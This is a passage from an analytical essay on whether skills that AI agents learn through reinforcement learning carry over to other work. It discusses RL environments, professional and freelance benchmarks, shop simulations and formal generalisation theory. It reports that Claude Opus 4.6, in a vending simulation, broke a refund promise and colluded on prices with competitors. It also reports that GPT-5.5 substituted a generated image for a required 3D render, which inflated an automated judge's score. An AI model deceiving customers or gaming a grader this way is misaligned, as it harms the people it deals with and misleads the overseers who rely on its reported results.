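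In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei defended the bet with an analogy from pretraining. GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, trained on a narrow collection of literary text, and getting better at predicting that text didn't help much with other kinds. Generalisation appeared with GPT-2, which trained on a wide range of web pages. Amodei expects generalisation from RL to increase in the same way, because developers began with maths competitions, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks.

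The analogy is reasonable, but broad text also contains some target data for almost every subject. The language model trained only on text from before 1931 could barely program, even though that text covered a great many subjects. Breadth may therefore have helped GPT-2 partly because broad text included target data. If RL works the same way, developers could get a very capable model by training on most kinds of work, but they would still need that coverage. Developers could also download existing web text, whereas someone has to build each RL environment.

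Mechanize had proposed a way around that expense in June 2025. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that RL is where language models were before GPT-3, because developers train models in a few narrow settings and the resulting skills break down outside them. They expect training across thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt quickly to new tasks.

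The estimate by Barnett and colleagues of the practice required starts from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that trained on about 600,000 maths problems. A person spending five minutes on each would need 50,000 hours, or about six years without a break. Using as much computation for RL as leading developers use for pretraining would take about a thousand times as much practice, or 6,000 years at a person's pace. Barnett and colleagues round this to 10,000 years because the estimate is so rough. If each task took a person an hour, 6,000 years would mean about 50 million tasks, which would cost $50 billion at $1,000 each.

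Barnett and colleagues propose existing software as a cheaper source of tasks. In their "replication training", a model receives a detailed specification and has to write a program that behaves exactly like the original. A grader can then run both programs on the same inputs and check the model's outputs against the original's. They suggest starting with small encryption tools and moving on to websites, professional software and games. The larger projects would require a model to work carefully for the equivalent of months and recover from its own mistakes.

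They admit that good tests still take a lot of engineering and that programmers rarely have to copy software exactly. They also doubt that the proposal would lead to full automation, because a model could become an excellent programmer and still be bad at management or at planning outside software. These reservations are more persuasive because Mechanize sells environments and so has a commercial interest in the proposal. In November 2026, Ege Erdil, one of the three, still gave 2040 as a median date for full automation (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

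Laboratories' purchases suggest that breadth helps only up to a point. Maths tasks are among the easiest to make, but a founder told Barber and Denain that they don't transfer as well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. Demand for office tasks was growing fast. Buyers probably wouldn't pay for elaborate copies of business software if more maths problems improved office work as much. Scale AI's executive told Kantrowitz that there was proof of some generalisation, but it had "fundamental limitations".

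Patel sees another sign of limits in Amodei's remark in their interview that a model trained on short inputs may do worse on long ones. If skills don't carry over even from short inputs to long ones, Patel asks, how would they carry over from office tasks to building a business? He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is. Amodei was talking about how much text a model can handle at once, and a model that has trouble with a very long document could still be good at planning a long project.

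### Why computer use lagged behind code

Computer use means operating software as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In June, Patel found it odd that AI had improved much more slowly at this than at maths and code, because it is easy to check results such as whether the right item was ordered.

He gives two familiar reasons. Models see much less good material that combines images and text in pretraining, and video takes up a lot of their limited input. But he thinks people underrate a third. A task also has to be what Patel calls "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point. A task can meet one condition without the other:

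| Task | Can a program check the result? | Can a thousand agents try it from the same state? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug in a software repository | Yes, by running tests | Yes |
| Order an item on Amazon | Yes | No, because Amazon blocks most agents |
| Order an item on a copy of a shop | Yes | Yes |
| Make good slides in a copy of PowerPoint | Only roughly, with a rubric | Yes |

Companies that block automated access are a real obstacle. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent, and Google has tightened its limits on automated access to products such as Gmail. Those limits also make the products harder to copy. Laboratories need their models to attempt a task such as buying something on Amazon many times, because models learn far less from each attempt than people do.

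Patel's explanation fits the contrast with code, but it may be incomplete. OpenAI already had hundreds of copied websites in January, yet computer use still seemed slow to Patel in June. The copies may have been poor, or the shortage of visual training data may have mattered more than he thought. Either way, the lag is evidence against strong transfer, because well over a year of heavy practice on maths and code had not made models comparably good at using a website.

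By November agents were in wider use. Zvi, in *AI #196*, said shopping and other commerce by agents was rising rapidly, and ChinaTalk attributes a model's sudden ability to work in Slack or Google Docs to training in those environments. But Patel said that month that GPT-6 couldn't do his video editor's job, which also takes taste and a knowledge of the audience. Erdil expected models that could beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, to arrive only in the following year. These signs of progress aren't measured success rates, so they don't show how much of the gap with coding has closed.

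### Models that build their own practice software

Models that are good at programming could make copying software much cheaper. A coding model could write a copy of an expense-report system, fill it with invented employees and receipts, and write tasks with a grader for each. A thousand agents could then practise in identical copies. Patel expects computer use to improve greatly once models can make accurate copies, and notes that rebuilding a whole application is also good coding practice. This approach resembles Mechanize's replication training, but other agents would then practise in the finished program.

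In this arrangement, coding skill is used to produce practice material for the target domain, but the agent still needs the practice. The agent that files expense reports must still attempt the task thousands of times. Because producing the material takes less human labour, a developer could afford to cover many more programs, including ones too obscure to justify a $20,000 copy.

Parts of the process are already automated. For the coding tasks in SWE-rebench, a language model reads each repository and writes its installation instructions. ChinaTalk suggests that a developer who waits long enough might as well have GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, build a training environment for making slides instead of buying one. In a piece for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), a year before his June essay, Patel doubted that a model could create practice problems to fix its own weaknesses, writing that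 this "just sounds really hard".

Quality is the main difficulty. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many people use AI to build buggy websites that are useless for training. The problem resembles the simulation-to-reality gap in robotics. An agent trained on a copy of a website that never logs it out or runs out of stock may get stuck when the real site does. If one model writes both the program and the grader, it may make the same mistake in both, and the agent will earn rewards for the wrong behaviour.

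A copy also reproduces only the software. A model can rebuild Slack's buttons and channels from what it sees on the screen, but not the colleague who gives a vague answer or the manager who changes the deadline. Another model can play those people, but the quality of the practice then depends on how realistically it behaves. This realism matters much more for settling a dispute with a supplier than for booking a meeting room.

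### The mathematics results and Patel's change of view

On 13 November 2026 Patel said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and in 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

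Patel thinks AI research will go the same way because much of it consists of well-defined problems with measurable results. For example, a researcher can train a model with a new method and test whether the model predicts unseen text better. He argues that solving such problems is worth even more in AI research than in mathematics, where the main aim is understanding, because an AI company can use a method that works even if nobody knows why.

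This reverses part of the December argument, in which Patel found it very implausible that an automated researcher could discover how to make AI learn well while lacking a child's basic learning abilities. He now thinks it can happen. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still says that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems. His forecast relies on narrow skill in AI research producing better AI, which could then learn the other jobs. It doesn't require skill in mathematics to carry over to those jobs directly.

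The mathematics results are good evidence of transfer within mathematics. Developers train models on problems with known answers, and the models then solved problems that nobody had solved before. Patel grants that progress has been fastest in areas where results are easy to check, such as finding counterexamples. But according to Zvi, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge also proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, which required a proof that the statement is true. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful new questions in mathematics, but even if it can't, the models have solved some of the hardest existing problems.

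The same results count slightly against strong transfer across subjects. Patel once asked Grant Sanderson whether an AI that could win gold at the Olympiad wouldn't simply be AGI, and Sanderson replied that it would be one more benchmark. In the mid-2026 interview *Grant Sanderson*, Patel says Sanderson was right. If practice in mathematics improved models' skills in other fields equally, those fields would have advanced about as fast, and Patel says none has. Models have become much better at almost everything since GPT-3, but developers also trained them directly on much of it, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from mathematics.

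Researchers disagree about whether automating AI research will lead to general ability. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to automate AI research as it has automated mathematics, with much faster progress in the next year or two. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that models will become superhuman at the engineering side of AI research within a few years, but thinks this will make experiments easier without making the resulting models very different in kind.

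Patel takes a related objection about data from a commenter, Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into tasks that a model can practise without cheating. Patel replies that a study he commissioned found that better data explains more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better network designs do. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without being experts in any other field.

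That answers Wu for pretraining, but not for RL environments. A founder told Barber and Denain that domain knowledge and expert prompting matter more than machine-learning skills for making tasks, and Kourabi and Patel report that doctors, lawyers and finance professionals help write them. An automated AI researcher could take over the filtering at once. To make the environments, it would also have to know what a good tax return or discharge letter looks like, or invent a way of learning that needs far fewer examples of them.

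## Open-ended paid work and running a business

A training environment needs a grader and a starting point that a developer can restore, and much paid work has neither. A client may dislike a design without being able to explain why, and a shopkeeper can't rerun last month at different prices. If agents trained mostly on code and other checkable tasks do such work well, some of their skill has probably carried over. Such evidence is imperfect, because developers seldom disclose what else they trained their models on.

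### Professional documents and freelance projects

GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, covers 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and each task takes a person about seven hours on average. The model receives a request and any reference files, and produces a document, spreadsheet or other file. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare it with a human expert's version without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the human version in 70.9% of comparisons in December 2025, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 83% in March 2026.

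GPT-5.2 matched professionals on 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as 3D modelling, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare this work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

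Both benchmarks use human judges and real professional work, so the difference between 71% and 2.5% probably comes mainly from the choice of tasks. GDPval consists largely of writing, calculation and presentation, which suit a language model. A Remote Labor Index project may require a dimensioned floor plan or a one-minute animated advertisement. In late 2025, skill at GDPval's tasks clearly didn't bring comparable skill at Remote Labor Index projects.

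Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly since then:

| Model | Projects done at least as well as by the professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first five figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last three come from comparisons that Anthropic published in November, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

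Part of the rise comes from changes in how the agents were run, rather than from better models. Starting with GPT-5.5, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticises each draft as a demanding client would. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the other two models in that round, because it costs more to run.

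Coding skill probably helped too. An agent can build a 3D model or an animation by writing a script for a program such as Blender, so coding skill can help with work that looks nothing like programming. But AI developers also buy practice tasks from designers and other professionals, and we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

The index also leaves out the work that would be the hardest test of transfer. Scale Labs excluded projects that required direct contact with the client or long-term evaluation, such as running an advertising campaign for six months and adjusting it to the results.

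### Why a program can't yet grade this work

Human grading is slow, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The center calibrated it on earlier models, for which human graders had passed 3.3% of projects. The judge passed far too many projects from newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human graders did.

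In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude and untextured, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge can catch this only by inspecting the 3D file, which requires the same skill with professional software that the agents lack.

A developer who used such a judge as a source of reward would be training a model on the judge's mistakes. Even if the judge passed every good project from Opus 4.8, people had rejected more than half of the projects it would pass. GDPval has a milder form of the problem, since OpenAI's automated grader agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another.

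### Running a shop

A simulated business can be graded automatically, because a program can read the bank balance. In Vending-Bench 2, which the company Andon Labs released in 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. It finds suppliers by email, negotiates, orders stock and sets prices. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, far less than the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy would earn.

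Some of that profit came from conduct that a real owner would regret. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund but didn't pay it, and it agreed on prices with competitors. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise the balance, and the simulation had no legal penalties or bad word of mouth. Practice in such a simulator could make an agent worse at running a real shop unless someone adds those consequences.

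In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15, Claude only noted the request for later. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let staff talk it into discounts.

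Anthropic suspected that the model gave in so easily because it had been trained to be helpful. If so, this was negative transfer, because a habit that is useful in a chatbot lost money when the model ran a shop. In a second phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The agent was still naive. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until a staff member pointed out that onion futures have been illegal in the US since 1958.

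These shops are weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable than the ones that ran them. Zvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business professor Ethan Mollick, who calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", asked it to start a profitable business. It is too soon after the model's launch to judge the result.

### Uneven success within one occupation

Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, graded to the standard Epoch expects of staff. In February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho had tried to hand over parts of his job to AI, which failed every task. By October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong,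 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard for an employee.

Meeting two-thirds of the criteria may not save two-thirds of the work, since an expert still has to find the mistake in a research article with a wrong central figure. By contrast, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. That improvement evidently didn't carry over to reliable research work.

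OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on work inside a single occupation. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four human hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied greatly with the kind of task:

| Task | Completed without help |
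|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run and serve models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments appear in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

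Code for serving models is at the bottom of the table, even though developers train on code more than on almost anything else, so success depends on more than how closely a task resembles the training. Such code has to run fast on specialised hardware and fit a company's private systems, and few public repositories offer practice in that. Monitoring a run may also be easier, since it mostly means watching measurements and noticing when something goes wrong. The table therefore reflects difficulty as well as transfer, and the two are hard to separate without knowing how long each kind of task takes a person.

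OpenAI warned that part of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers may learn which tasks to keep for themselves, which would exaggerate the agents' improvement, or they may trust better agents with harder tasks, which would hide some of it.

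Even so, a gap of 54 points between tasks in the same company is evidence against treating "AI research" or "coding" as one domain. Toner's estimate of how much data automation needs depended on how broad a domain is, and a narrow definition seems more accurate here, at least for the hardest parts of the job. The 29% figure for building environments also matters for the plan to have models create their own practice software, because people still have to do or repair most of that work.

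AI's ability in mathematics is uneven in the same way. In the mid-2026 interview with Patel, Grant Sanderson calls AI's unevenness "fractal", meaning that even a subject where AI excels has its own strong and weak spots. At the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad, AI could solve the geometry problem in 19 seconds by brute force but struggled with two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Sanderson thinks it would have won gold if the test had included more geometry.

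Sanderson also doubts that the same things limit AI in mathematics and in office work. A model that has read all of number theory and quantum physics might solve a famous problem by noticing a link between the two. A video editor instead needs to recognize which ten seconds of footage are boring.

### Do scores on different tests rise together?

Despite this unevenness, models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in publicly available models' scores on standard benchmarks. More recently, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch's general index of capabilities in October, and scored within a percentage point of each other on the Remote Labor Index.

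The shared factor could appear whether or not general ability carries over from task to task. Suppose three developers have training budgets of 1, 2 and 4 units, and each spends half on law and half on code. Even if practice in one subject does nothing for the other, the developer with the biggest budget will come first in both, and the scores will rise together perfectly. The pattern would look the same if all three had trained only on code and all their skill carried over to law.

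Differences between developers' models suggest that training choices matter. In a 2025 analysis for Epoch, Greg Burnham found a second, smaller factor that he called "Claudiness". Anthropic's models tended to be better at agent tasks, and worse at mathematics and vision, than their general level would predict. A company's training priorities could easily produce this pattern, but general ability alone would not.

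An experiment can separate the two explanations by changing only the subject of the training, as Yang and colleagues did with small models. For the largest models, the closest evidence is a rise in scores on tasks that the developer left out of training. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced substantial progress on robotics, and Zvi quotes the company as saying that this includes robot tasks on which Fable 5.2 was never explicitly trained. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 had a 64.9% success rate on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

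This is better evidence of transfer than a correlation, because a language model controls robot arms on tasks it hasn't practised. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had said how much it trained the model on other robot tasks, because learning to unscrew a bottle cap after practising with jars is a much smaller step than learning it from code.

### Task length and difficulty

METR's time horizons also vary between kinds of work. In a 2025 comparison across nine benchmarks, METR found horizons of roughly one to three hours for software, competition mathematics and science questions, but only a couple of minutes for operating a computer by sight. Horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software, while Tesla's driving software improved far more slowly. The absolute figures are now well out of date, but the gap between programming and computer use shows that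 the models were not applying one general skill to both.

The Center for AI Safety found that a time horizon is not a meaningful measure on the Remote Labor Index, because agents succeeded about as often on projects that had taken people a long time as on short ones, or slightly more often. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly. Agents' success seems to depend more on what a project requires than on how long it takes a person.

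Long tasks are also getting hard to score. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR obtained three different time horizons for one model, depending on how it counted disputed runs. Counting them as successes gave an estimate of more than 270 hours, and METR considered none of the three figures robust.

### From short tasks to long ones

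Developers can collect many short attempts with the resources needed for one long one, so it matters whether skill at short tasks extends to long ones. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, define this kind of generalization precisely for agents that must reach a goal, such as a robot told to walk to a particular spot. Let s be the agent's current state, g its goal and d(s, g) the distance from s to g, measured in time. The distance can differ by direction, since walking uphill takes longer than walking down, but going through a third state is never shorter than going directly.

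A policy generalises over the horizon if acting optimally for all goals less than some fixed distance away guarantees that it acts optimally for goals at any distance.

This holds if the policy has a property called planning invariance:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

Here π gives the probability of each action a, and w is a waypoint on the best route from s to g. The equation means that the agent takes the same action whether someone names the final goal or only the next waypoint. The proof works by doubling:

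1. Assume that the policy acts optimally whenever the goal is less than c away.
2. Take a goal up to 2c away. A waypoint halfway there is less than c from the start, so the policy acts optimally towards it.
3. By planning invariance, the policy takes the same action towards the distant goal, so that action is optimal too.
4. The policy is therefore optimal up to 2c, and the same argument extends this to 4c, 8c and any greater distance.

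Myers and colleagues also show that a policy without planning invariance can be perfect up to some distance and fail one step beyond it.

Real agents make errors, so the analysis uses η for the share of its success rate that an agent keeps each time the distance doubles. An agent's "reach" is the sum of its success rates over all distances. In the worst case, the reach is 1 + η/(1 − 2η) when η is below a half, and infinite when η is a half or more. With η = 0.1 the reach is 1.125, barely more than the reach of 1 that an agent has with no generalisation.

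An agent with infinite reach can still fail at most long tasks. Going from one hour of work to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 11 doublings. An agent that always succeeds at one-hour tasks would succeed at year-long ones 0.05% of the time if η is 0.5, 9% if it is 0.8 and 31% if it is 0.9. To succeed half the time, it would need an η of about 0.94.

In a simple navigation task, the best method had an η of about 0.8. In harder simulations, Myers and colleagues trained agents on goals up to 10 metres away and tested them on more distant ones. The table shows η for the best method and a standard one:

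| Distance doubled | Four-legged robot in a maze, best method | Same, standard method | Humanoid, best method | Same, standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 10 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| From 15 to 30 m | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| From 25 to 50 m | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Skill extended well past the training distance, and the learning method made a large difference in the maze. But η fell as the distance grew, so forecasts for very long tasks based on measurements from moderately long ones would have been far too optimistic.

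The proof also assumes that the agent has already mastered short trips from every state it will meet. A walking robot can cover a whole maze in short trips, but a company in its third year may face a lawsuit, a price war or a founder who wants to leave. These situations don't occur in simulations of a company's first week, even if a thousand companies are simulated. Myers and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover unseen states, and they name language-based agents as future work.

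Patel took Amodei's remark about long inputs as a sign that skill at short tasks may not extend to long ones. The remark implies that η is below 1 for input length, but not how far below. An agent can partly avoid the problem by keeping notes and rereading only what it needs. The remark matters more for another hope Patel describes in the June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, that a model could fit an employee's first six months of experience into its input instead of learning from that experience by changing its weights.

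OpenAI's figures allow a rough newer estimate of η. Tasks of four to eight hours are about twice as long as tasks of two to four hours. In March, success on the longer tasks was 13/23, or 57%, of success on the shorter ones. By October it was 35/46, or 76%. On the Remote Labor Index, the corresponding figure is around 100%. These ratios don't strictly measure η, because the two groups of tasks differ in more than length and OpenAI doesn't disclose how long its training tasks were. Still, agents' success now falls by a smaller proportion as tasks get longer than it did in the spring. If the October ratio held for each further doubling of task length, success would fall to about 3% for year-long projects.

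### Excellent benchmarks and a lasting gap

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked three AI researchers what technical reason could explain a lack of superintelligence in 2036 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a scenario in which AI is extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment but never quite copes with the real world. The simulation-to-reality gap seen in robotics would then extend to all work.

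Millidge thinks this scenario is unlikely because RL already produces some of the generalisation it rules out. For it to happen, learning to learn would have to generalise very badly, and researchers would also have to fail to make models that keep learning after release.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed with the scenario as an explanation and described how it might feel to live through it. People are amazed by a new model and declare that AGI has arrived, but after a month of use the model starts to seem dumb. Schulman said this cycle could repeat more often than people expect, because a model's weakest skills hold back the rest. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times as productive. For example, if AI did 60% of a researcher's work instantly and none of the other 40%, the researcher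 would work only 2.5 times as fast.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. This counts against a permanent gap, because the index uses real projects that no program can grade reliably. Epoch's results and OpenAI's 25% better fit Schulman's picture, in which models are impressive but still need an employee working with them.

Schulman said it is hard to predict when generalisation will happen, according to 张 (Zhang) in *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese account of the conversation with a transcript. Training on a task reliably improves performance on that task, but the most important advances have often come from generalisation that nobody had good reason to expect. His examples were pretraining on text, which produced a wide range of skills, and the spread of skill from checkable tasks to less checkable ones. In OpenAI's early days, some people thought predicting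 the next word could never lead to intelligence, because the interesting parts would get lost in the noise.

That history is a reason to be only modestly confident in any forecast that transfer will stop, but it doesn't show how far the second example extends. The three researchers gave different predictions of when AI could work as a remote employee on complex projects for a month. Schulman expected a usable version in about a year, good at some things and less good at others. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, also said a year if the work has good software interfaces, but two if the agent has to use a web browser. Millidge said three, because real jobs contain so many scattered, unusual tasks. Millidge expects the longest delays in small fields that AI could learn in principle but that nobody has yet chosen to spend computation on.

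## Why transfer succeeds in some cases and fails in others

Whether small, neglected fields will each need their own training data depends on why skills have carried over in some cases and not in others. The table lists the main cases. "None added" means that the experiment supplied no data from the target task, though the model's earlier training may have contained some.

| Source | Target | Target data | Result |
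|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking | Real sand, mud and stairs | None | No failures on sand or mud; 70% of stair descents |
| Simulated drone flight | A real race track | About 50 seconds, plus earlier flights | Won 15 of 25 races against human champions |
| Simulated object handling | The same tasks on a real robot | None added | 66.7% success, against 46.7% after 100 real demonstrations |
| Fewer than 4,000 CoinRun levels | New CoinRun levels | None | Much worse than on familiar levels |
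| Varied XLand tasks | New XLand tasks | Up to 13 short attempts | Scored above 0.8 on 72% of tasks |
| More than 1,000 video games | A game left out of training | 30 hours of play | 52% better at combat, 5% better at tasks unique to the game |
| Players' game clips | A four-legged robot in an office | Eight minutes | Usually avoided obstacles; no comparison without the clips |
| Invented tables | Real tables | Rows with known answers | Needed about half as many rows |
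| English text | Python code | 10^6 to 10^10 characters | Saving factor from about 600 down to 1.3 |
| Logic problems | Maths | None added | +24.2 points |
| Maths | Logic problems | None added | +9.0 points, against +76.6 from practising logic |
| Text games | Reasoning Gym problems | None added | +7.4 points |
| Text games | Maths contests | None added | No measurable change |
| Code and search | Other software tools | None added | No gain on three benchmarks |
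| Undisclosed | Freelance projects | Undisclosed | From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year |

### Coverage

The simplest explanation is that a skill works wherever conditions resemble those in training. In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues made this precise for predictors that sort things into two classes. Their example is a spam filter that trains on some users' mail and then works for a new user. Apart from a correction for limited samples, their bound is:

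target error ≤ source error + distance + λ

- **Source error** is how often the filter is wrong about the kind of mail it trained on. Suppose this is 3%.
- **Distance** measures how differently filters can behave on the two kinds of mail. Any two filters disagree about some share of the old users' mail and some share of the new user's. The distance is the largest gap between those shares that any pair of filters produces. If the worst pair disagrees about 5% of the old mail and 15% of the new, the distance is 10 points.
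- **λ** is the error of the best shared filter, meaning the one with the lowest combined error on both kinds of mail. If it is wrong about 1% of each, λ is 2 points.

The trained filter's error rate on the new user's mail is then at most 3 + 10 + 2 = 15%. The trained filter misclassifies 3% of the old mail and the best shared filter misclassifies 1%, so they disagree on at most 4% of it. On the new mail, their disagreement can be at most 10 points higher, or 14%. The shared filter misclassifies 1% of the new mail, so the trained filter misclassifies at most 15%.

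A developer can estimate the distance without knowing which of the new user's emails are spam, by training a classifier to distinguish those emails from the training emails. If the best classifier misclassifies 45% of each set, the distance is 10 points. If it makes no mistakes, the distance is 100 points and the bound guarantees nothing. Levine's argument about robots is based on a similar idea, that simulated data help only where the model can't distinguish them from real data.

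The bound rarely gives a useful number for modern systems, because the correction for limited samples grows with the flexibility of the predictors. By the paper's formula, even a very simple type of filter would need about a million emails of each kind to reduce the correction to 7 percentage points. For a large neural network, the bound would normally exceed 100%. It still helps separate what can go wrong, since more practice in the source domain reduces only the source error.

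Domain randomization can work even if the simulated worlds don't resemble reality on average, as long as they include it. The distance term doesn't capture this. Suppose conditions like those of the real robot make up 10% of the simulated ones, and the robot fails in 0.5% of all simulated attempts. Even if every failure happened in that 10%, the failure rate there would be only 5%. Widening the ranges of simulated conditions makes them more likely to include reality, but it also shrinks the share that resembles it, which weakens the guarantee.

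Coverage, in the sense of the source looking like the target, explains less about transfer in language-model agents. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one text environment at a time and tested it in three others. Practice at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared the model better for tasks in a simulated science laboratory than practice in a simulated household did, even though the household tasks look far more like laboratory work. Creus Castanyer and colleagues cite a similar result, in which practice at Sokoban or Tetris improved a model's performance on a simulated shopping site.

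The environments that transferred best in the experiments by Liu and colleagues gave the agent a lot of information to sort through and required long plans. With only four environments, these two factors could match the results by chance. But the researchers also tested the first factor directly by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training, and performance in unfamiliar environments improved. In their early runs, scores in unfamiliar environments fell as training went on, so the better training environments were better partly because they lowered those scores less.

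### Task diversity

Agents trained on a few thousand levels of the game CoinRun did badly on new levels generated by the same program, so the problem was too few training levels rather than the wrong kind.

A learner can handle a set of tasks by memorising the answers or by finding a method that works for all of them. Suppose every shop it has visited sells apples at $1, $2 or $5 a kilo, and a new shop sells 2 kilos for $6. To work out the new price per kilo, a learner that memorised the three prices picks the closest match, $2, while one that learned to divide gets $3.

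*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested which of these a transformer learns. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights, like the prices of eight fruits. The transformer saw up to 16 examples, like fruit baskets with slightly inaccurate totals, and had to predict each total from the baskets before it. The researchers varied how many lists they used in training.

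When trained on up to about 64 lists, the network behaved like the memoriser and did very well on those lists but badly on new ones. With more lists it improved on new ones, and its behaviour changed decisively somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 lists. Below this threshold, more examples of each list made the network behave more like the memoriser, while above it they made the network behave more like ridge regression, a standard general method for such problems.

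A perfectly trained network would never switch from memorising its training tasks to learning the general method. The derivation for networks trained on invented tasks shows that the best prediction treats the training tasks as the only possible ones, so a network that learns the general method has failed to minimise its training loss. The threshold of task variety needed for the switch is higher for problems with more weights and for larger networks, and lower when training penalises large parameter values. A developer who moves to a bigger model may therefore need more varied tasks to keep it from memorising.

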